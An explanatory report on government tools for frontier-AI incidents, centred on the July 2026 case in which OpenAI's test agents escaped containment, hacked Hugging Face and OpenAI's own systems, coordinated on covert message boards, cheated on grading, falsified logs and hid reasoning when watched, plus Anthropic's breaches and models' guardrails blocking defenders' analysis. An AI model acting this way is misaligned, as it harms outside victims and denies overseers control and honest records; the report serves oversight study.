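# How legislatures and executives respond to security incidents in frontier AI

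## What counts as an incident and what governments can do about one

A security incident in frontier AI is an event in which someone steals or misuses one of the most capable AI models of its time, the model acts outside the limits its developer set, or the developer's safeguards stop working. The subject drew wide political attention in July 2026, when the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Governments can respond in many ways, from sending a letter of questions to ordering a model off the market. Most of these tools are weaker than they sound, at least in the United States, and some do not cover the kind of failure disclosed in July 2026.

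### Frontier models, agents and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually rely on the amount of computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including those used in later fine-tuning. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, because a developer that finds a way to train with less of it could build an equally capable model below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and recommend changes.

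An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using other computer systems. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June that the most critical structural shift of the past year was from typing prompts by hand to deploying autonomous agents. This matters for incidents because an agent can act on its own bad output, whereas a chatbot needs a person to do so.

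The term "loss of control" causes trouble because its definitions set different thresholds. In the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that several governments back, it means that nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and that there is "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that breaks into another company's network does not meet this definition if engineers then switch it off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes this definition alongside a less demanding one from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a still lower threshold, which a system meets if it operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, even if it harms nobody. Under the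 loosest readings, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails counts.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed these definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees of loss of control instead. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. They worry that without such distinctions officials will either raise false alarms over small events or miss early warnings. In the plain sense, which fits the events of 2026, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot prevent it or stop it in time. Most events of that sort would be deviations on the Stix scale.

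### Who failed, and at what stage

Three kinds of failure tend to get lumped together as "AI incidents".

- An outsider steals or misuses a model. House Republicans asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify after a foreign adversary used a commercial AI system to run nearly all of a cyber operation, according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack*.
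- A model acts outside its limits, as the agents did that hacked other companies in July 2026.
- A developer's safeguards fail and nothing visibly bad happens. Lawmakers writing to OpenAI cited a Reuters report, as Rozen noted, of cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

The first kind has a human culprit, and ordinary criminal law has a good deal to work with. The second usually has a victim who can complain. The last has neither, so a government will probably learn of it only if the company volunteers the information, a law compels a report or an employee talks. (SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.)

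The timing of the failure also matters. A model is trained, then used internally for the company's own work or testing, and then perhaps released. Many legal duties begin at release. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. Providing it to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count. A model can therefore run inside a company for months, with tools and network access, before the company must publish any document about it.

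SB 53 covers part of that gap. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory incident reporting and greater visibility into internal deployments, arguing that voluntary company reports have proven insufficient. The July breaches happened during testing, so the coverage of internal use matters in practice.

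### From a letter to a subpoena

The weakest tool is a letter of inquiry, which any member of Congress can send for any reason, including a news story. Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* (2025), a law firm's guide to congressional investigations, describes the reply as legally voluntary unless a subpoena follows, though political pressure may make it risky not to respond. If a company does respond, a false statement to congressional staff can be a felony even when the speaker is not under oath.

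An invitation to a hearing is a slightly stronger measure. The majority party controls hearings, and members of the minority cannot convene one, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web pointed out when House Democrats asked for AI executives to testify. A witness can decline an invitation, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did in September 2026, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Declining brings bad press and makes a subpoena more likely. Members of the European Parliament can also write letters and invite executives, but they have no equivalent of the American subpoena. In the EU, the European Commission, which is the executive branch, has the power to compel answers.

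A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Congress needs a legislative purpose to issue one, which courts read broadly, and a safety failure at an AI developer would qualify without much strain. The route from a polite request to a prison sentence runs roughly like this:

1. Committee staff ask for documents, a briefing or an interview. Most inquiries never go further.
2. If the company resists, the committee authorises a subpoena. Most House chairs can do this alone, while most Senate chairs need the agreement of the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) or a committee vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). The Senate Homeland Security Committee is an exception. Its chair need only give the ranking member notice, normally 72 hours excluding weekends.
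3. The company complies, negotiates or objects. It can argue that the matter lies outside the committee's jurisdiction, that the committee broke its own rules, or that attorney-client privilege protects the documents. In most circumstances it cannot get a court to block the subpoena in advance.
4. If the company or witness still refuses, the committee votes on a contempt resolution.
5. The full House or Senate votes on it. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster, so the resolution needs 60 votes in practice.
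6. The chamber refers the case to the Justice Department, and a federal prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. Contempt is a misdemeanor. The House practice manual that GPO, the government's printer, publishes gives the maximum as a $1,000 fine and a year in prison.

The fifth step is partly in dispute. In August 2026 the Senate Homeland Security Committee voted eight to seven to hold Anthony Fauci, the former head of the federal infectious-disease institute, in contempt, and its chair, Rand Paul, took the resolution to the Justice Department without a Senate vote. Shaub (2026), in *A Senate committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt. Now what?*, argues that the statute and a 1966 appeals court ruling forbid skipping that vote. The law firm Covington (2026) treats the question as unsettled. The dispute does not concern AI, but a subcommittee of the same committee held the September hearing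 on AI agents.

Most cases end at the sixth step. Under the statute, prosecutors have a "duty", but the Justice Department maintains that it can always decline to prosecute, as it did when the House referred Attorney General Merrick Garland in 2024. Contempt therefore works best when Congress and the president want the same thing, and even then it is slow. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, was indicted in November 2021 and entered prison in July 2024. He and Peter Navarro, another Trump ally, each served four months (Grisales, 2026). Frontier developers release several generations of models in the time one such case takes.

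Criminal contempt also punishes a witness without necessarily producing the documents, so a chamber can sue to get them. The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025) explains that a statute lets the Senate ask a federal court in Washington to enforce a subpoena if the full Senate approves. The House has no such statute and relies on lower-court rulings that have let it sue. Each chamber also has an "inherent" power to try people and punish them itself, but neither has used it since 1935.

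The closest precedent for an AI executive who defies a congressional subpoena is probably Ralph de la Torre, who ran the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care. A Senate committee subpoenaed him in July 2024, he failed to appear, and in September the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt, the first time it had done so since 1971. Two months from subpoena to contempt is quick by congressional standards, but that speed required a unanimous Senate. De la Torre resigned as chief executive within days of the vote. He also sued the committee, and an appeals court dismissed his arguments as "wholly meritless", according to Shaub.

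An executive who appears can still invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. A corporation has no such right, so a subpoena for the company's test logs and internal messages may give a committee more information than one for the chief executive.

### Reporting duties, reviews, fines and stop orders

An incident reporting duty requires a company to report any event that meets a legal definition, even if nobody in government has asked about it or heard of it. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Both legal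 definitions are narrower than the terms suggest, so a frightening event may not have to be reported.

Pre-release review means that a government tests a model before the developer makes it widely available. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for this review for models that agencies designate because of their advanced cyber capabilities. But an executive order directs federal agencies, and penalizing a private company that refuses would require a statute. The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale. The European Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. Under a 2026 Commission regulation, it can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or to the source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers that refuse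 access face fines. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so do companies that ignore a request for information, wherever they are headquartered. In the United States, answering such a request can be voluntary.

The Commission can impose much larger fines than California can. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only from "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says these powers begin on August 2, 2026. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the ceiling is €300 million, and a single Californian penalty could be negligible.

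The strongest tool is an order to suspend or withdraw a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. Despite the word "request", a provider that ignores one can face the same fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. These powers are separate from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

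SB 53 contains nothing similar. A developer that breaks its publication and reporting duties faces a financial penalty. At the federal level, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) complained in July that companies were building powerful systems without legally binding standards for safety or security. An American official who wants to stop a model has to go to court or use a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. Private parties can also go to court. Liu reported that one advocacy group has asked a California judge for an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. The injunction would restrict what the agents do without taking any model off the market.

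### Finding out and stopping

Letters, hearings, subpoenas and incident reports gather information. None of them requires a developer to delay a model, although a company might choose to wait because of what an inquiry could find. Fines make a release more expensive but do not forbid it. Only a stop order, or a review that the developer must pass before launch, can block a release outright. An order to withdraw a model from the market does little about a model that has not been released.

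In the EU, the same institution can demand documents, test the model and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. A US congressional committee that learns the same facts cannot order either step. It can publish the facts, refer them to prosecutors, or write a bill, which must then pass both chambers and avoid or override a presidential veto.

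## The July 2026 breaches by AI agents under test

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got online anyway, and hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

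Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to Liu. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The number launched is uncertain, because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts it at "tens of thousands", though its other figures match Painter's.

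The investigators found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model OpenAI never planned to release, and that the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

### Who noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. The July 16 entry draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the July 23 entry draws on Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

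| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | An agent in training uses a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to look for a file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | On-call staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop. |
| July 5–7 | After agent activity knocks out an internal service, OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber tests. |
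| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shuts them out on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement. It does not know who the attacker is. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
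| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting the tests down. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 23 | A White House official says that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, has received a briefing. |
| July 28 | OpenAI says that its agents also got into accounts on four other services. |

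In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate only in a narrow sense, because the alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the agents had gone on to attack, and staff saw no link to Hugging Face that day. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported this on July 25, citing people familiar with the investigation, and OpenAI's technical report later confirmed their account.

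Law enforcement therefore learned of the attack from the victim, before anyone had identified the attacker. The White House briefing became public two days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's technical report gives events to the minute but mentions no notice to any government, though the company may well have given one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a series of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on in the weeks before the breach. The on-call staff who investigated the June 27 alert knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand this, according to OpenAI, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

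This complicates any reporting duty whose deadline is counted from discovery, as California's is. A developer could argue that it discovered the problem on July 20, when it made the connection to Hugging Face. A regulator might argue for June 27, or even late May.

### What the agents took and what it cost

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's computing clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. One agent proposed a change to a private code repository, but the change never reached production.

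Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents' goals probably partly explain this. An attacker with the same access but different goals could have tried to plant malicious code in files that other developers download.

Other companies suffered smaller intrusions. OpenAI's July 28 update listed four accounts, on four services, that the agents had accessed. The agents used one to relay and stage their activity and another to store data, and they only read the other two. They also got into "a few" more accounts during other tests. The same day, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform was not breached.

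The agents also breached OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 they took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They set up connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI said that none of this affected customer data or its products.

The breaches mostly caused expense and disruption. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and advised users to change their access tokens. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports limited monetary harm and no physical injury. During the clean-up, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. The staff switched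 to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks. They continued the attack because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

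OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on July 25 and locked away its stored copies. On July 28 it announced that it had deactivated the model. The next day staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down too.

### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic confirmed its own hacking incidents within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Its agents reportedly got into three companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI agents*). In early August, when the White House called in the leading AI companies to discuss government testing, Al Jazeera's *White House to meet AI firms on advanced model safety* described breaches involving both developers as confirmed. Meta then made its own disclosure, and Anthropic had another incident in September.

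Breaches at several developers give legislators more reason for concern than one badly configured test at one company would have, because they suggest a problem with how the industry tests its most capable models. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. As far as outsiders can tell, few of these caused damage comparable to that at Hugging Face.

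### Two accounts of the OpenAI case

OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' report were both published on August 26. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's report covers the security failure from its first traces in the spring, the company's response, and its plans for tighter isolation and monitoring. The outside investigators studied what the agents did and why, mostly over a single week.

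Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI. They planned to spend two days at the company's offices but stayed for six because the first batches of data had gaps. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing for their analysis. They estimated that they had seen a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

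OpenAI also decided what they would look at. It set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on July 19. The agreed questions left out several matters that a government would want to know about:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security compromise went
- whether OpenAI investigated properly, and whether its fixes would work
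- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern

The investigators could not run the main research model and had no direct access to data in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text. The investigators wrote that, apart from cuts they flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One flagged cut concerned how OpenAI had trained the main model. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley later complained that the investigators had too little visibility and that OpenAI had withheld details from its own report.

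Another weakness of the outside investigation is that its three investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that they could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

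The two accounts agree on the outline of the attack but differ on motive. OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions, and in August it still described looking up answers as a primary driver. The outside investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's August summary partly supports this view, since it attributes many agents' persistence to their mistaken ideas about the grader.

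A disagreement about the logs matters more for oversight. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, and subtler tampering would have been harder to spot. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. A regulator that asks for a developer's logs after an incident would need to establish which record it is getting.

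### What the public learned only by the companies' choice

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the breach arguably fell outside the state laws that require incident reports. The White House's draft framework for advanced models has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that occur before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

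OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack would probably have come out anyway, because Hugging Face's staff had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own investigation. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated. A developer cannot count on staying anonymous when the victim is technically skilled and willing to speak up.

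Much of the rest had no outside witness. The public knows about the message boards in May, the June alert and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster because OpenAI wrote about them. Congress also depended largely on what OpenAI had disclosed. On July 31 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter's footnotes cite only OpenAI's own statements and news stories.

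A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses the wording and timing. On July 28 OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Axios noted that OpenAI was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model. Four weeks later the technical report revealed that a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services on July 19. OpenAI stressed that this was a distinct model with different later training. The July statement was true as worded, but officials weighing a release would surely have wanted to know about the July 19 incident too.

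In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki as another message board, but only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the activity. Reuters then reported that researchers had found unauthorised agent messages on more than 10 other websites, none of which OpenAI had disclosed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). The activity looked more like spam than hacking.

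## Congressional letters and the Senate hearing of September 2026

Members of Congress began writing to OpenAI ten days after it admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each answered one set of questions, and a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing at which neither company testified. The requests all relied on voluntary cooperation, and the companies' answers added little to what they were publishing anyway.

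The first request was a bipartisan letter from the House cybersecurity subcommittee on July 31. Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez signed the letter, asking how the agents had got around the safeguards and why nobody had spotted them sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

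### The August letters

On August 10, a group of House Democrats sent separate letters to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui of California led the effort. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, and 22 of them also signed the Anthropic letter, for a total of 51 signatures. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) mistakenly reported this total as 51 House Democrats.

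The same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Democrats could not schedule the hearings themselves.

In the letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) and the other signers asked the company to publish its logs and to answer 23 questions within two weeks. Many of the questions concerned the timeline, which OpenAI's technical report of August 26 later covered in detail. Others went well beyond Hugging Face:

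- How many times in the past year had a model running inside OpenAI acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events had the company disclosed to a government body, an affected outsider or the public?
- Had any model left notes or code that could help later models escape human control?
- How many unknown software flaws had the models discovered, and had OpenAI told the people who maintain that software?
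- Did the models that OpenAI was about to release belong to the same family as those in the attack?

The question about the past year is probably the most important for a legislature. Better engineering at one company might be enough if the July breaches were isolated, but the case for a reporting duty is much stronger if similar events happen every month and stay private.

The signers also pointed out that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity, but had left out certain safeguards prescribed by its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI justified this by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way of measuring this ability.

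Casar also led the letter to Anthropic, which contained 17 questions (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests run by an outside evaluator, Irregular. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, though the models had been told it was not. Anthropic classed the breaches as operational failures rather than failures of alignment (whether a model's goals match those its developer intended), arguing that the models had believed the internet was simulated.

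The signers doubted the evidence for this. It seemed to consist of the reasoning that the models wrote out during the tests, and Anthropic's researchers had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. In more technical detail than most congressional letters contain, the signers asked whether Anthropic had examined the models' internal activity or rerun the tests under changed conditions. The answer matters in practice because a company can quickly fix a network setting, but nobody has a reliable fix for a model that rationalises an attack.

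### What the companies answered

Anthropic answered on August 24, the day of the deadline, and OpenAI answered a week late, on August 31. Casar published both answers on September 2 through links in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Neither company released its logs.

OpenAI's answer relied heavily on existing material. Casar (2026) replied that OpenAI had pointed to a conference talk, a blog post, the outside investigators' report, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. OpenAI also said its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, but it had already described that work publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). For now, alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the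 activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Casar listed nine groups of questions that OpenAI had left unanswered. The company had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. A footnote mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not describe them or give their number. OpenAI had not explained the reported cases of disconnected monitoring, or how it had classified the attacking models under its Preparedness Framework. It had not named any law enforcement or government agency it had informed. It also had not said what happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

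Some of the demands were unreasonable. Casar wanted a commitment to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, which no developer could honestly give. Publishing full logs might have exposed passwords or unpatched software flaws, although OpenAI could have addressed much of that concern by giving congressional staff a confidential copy. Security is a less plausible reason for withholding a count of past incidents.

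Anthropic's answer seems to have been more informative about its own breaches, judging by Casar's reply (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. It started looking for breaches on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although the earliest breach dated from April. Casar concluded that nothing in the answer suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

The answer also said that one model, Mythos 5, had recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real. The model then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. This partly supports Anthropic's classification, since the model did hold a false belief. It also supports the signers' suspicion, because the model had considered the correct explanation before rejecting it. Anthropic said it had run follow-up experiments on the question but gave few results.

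Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not say how often its internal models had overstepped their limits in the past year. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed strange network traffic before July 23. He also asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable training or deployments until METR, the evaluation nonprofit, had finished an independent review of the breaches.

Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full, but as a member of the minority he could not enforce the deadline, and his main tool was publicity. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, notes that Democrats had spent Trump's second term debating how hard to fight while rarely being precise about the oversight tools a minority has.

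### Three senators write in one week

The second round of letters followed several setbacks for OpenAI. Its technical report had shown how many warnings it had missed, and outside researchers had found its agents' messages on a German wiki. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation, saying the companies were behaving irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

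Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, cited these warnings in a letter to Altman dated September 9. He announced an investigation and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after seeing agents misbehave. He asked 16 questions and, Axios reported, requested a wide range of documents about the incident and the company's internal policies. Kapko adds that the request covered internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions.

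Those records mattered more than another account of the attack would have. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's own report had largely settled what happened. The useful questions were why the tests restarted on July 8, who authorised that, and whether anyone senior heard about the strange behaviour a team saw in May. The article treats Hawley's involvement as the point when the pressure became bipartisan. Another Republican, Ogles, had acted in July, but he had asked only for a briefing.

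Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman the same day with seven questions. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and an explanation of how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert posts on public websites. The researchers who found the German site had suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June, so he asked when the company had learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it had not disclosed those incidents. He also asked whether OpenAI had denied the outside investigators any information they requested.

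OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. Blumenthal asked why the company had released it only weeks after failing to control less capable agents. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had ever rejected the committee's recommendations.

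A third senator, the Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen, instead called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This may be more practical, since those agencies, unlike most senators' offices, employ people who can read an intrusion log.

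| Date (2026) | From | To | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | 29 House Democrats | OpenAI | 23 questions and public logs | August 24 |
| August 10 | 22 of the same members | Anthropic | 17 questions and public logs | August 24 |
| September 2 | Casar | Both companies | Full answers to the August questions | September 15 |
| September 9 | Blumenthal | OpenAI | Seven questions | September 24 |
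| September 9 | Hawley | OpenAI | 16 questions and internal documents | October 1 |

OpenAI first responded to the senators by telling reporters that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. On September 9, the date on Hawley's letter, the company was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules. According to The Next Web, these rules would require written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. Such a requirement would have covered the events that OpenAI had just declined to count for Casar.

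The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for a one-hour bipartisan session on September 16, with speakers including Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the OpenAI breach.

### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee met on September 30, a day before OpenAI's answers were due. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The five witnesses were Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project.

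Hawley told the hearing that Altman had declined his invitation. Only a subpoena could have compelled Altman to attend, and neither the invitation nor the letter of September 9 was one. Rand Paul, who chairs the parent committee, needs only to notify its senior Democrat before issuing a subpoena. It is unclear whether Hawley considered asking for one, or what OpenAI sent him by October 1.

Painter mostly explained what the agents had done. He told senators that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the tests, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide the cheating. METR has separately called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

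Kokotajlo wanted much more transparency. He testified that several swarms of agents had gone rogue at OpenAI and that at least one had seriously compromised the company's own infrastructure, but that METR could investigate only one incident. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that policymakers do not know how many incidents occur because many may never become public.

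Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, along with stronger monitoring during training, testing and use. Kokotajlo, however, testified that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests will soon be almost worthless as evidence of what they will do elsewhere. He added that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently received some alignment training and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

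Hobbhahn urged companies to preserve the ability to read a model's reasoning, which investigators need if test results cannot settle the matter. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", according to Liu. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. Hobbhahn said developers could train a second model to translate, but he called that a very brittle solution.

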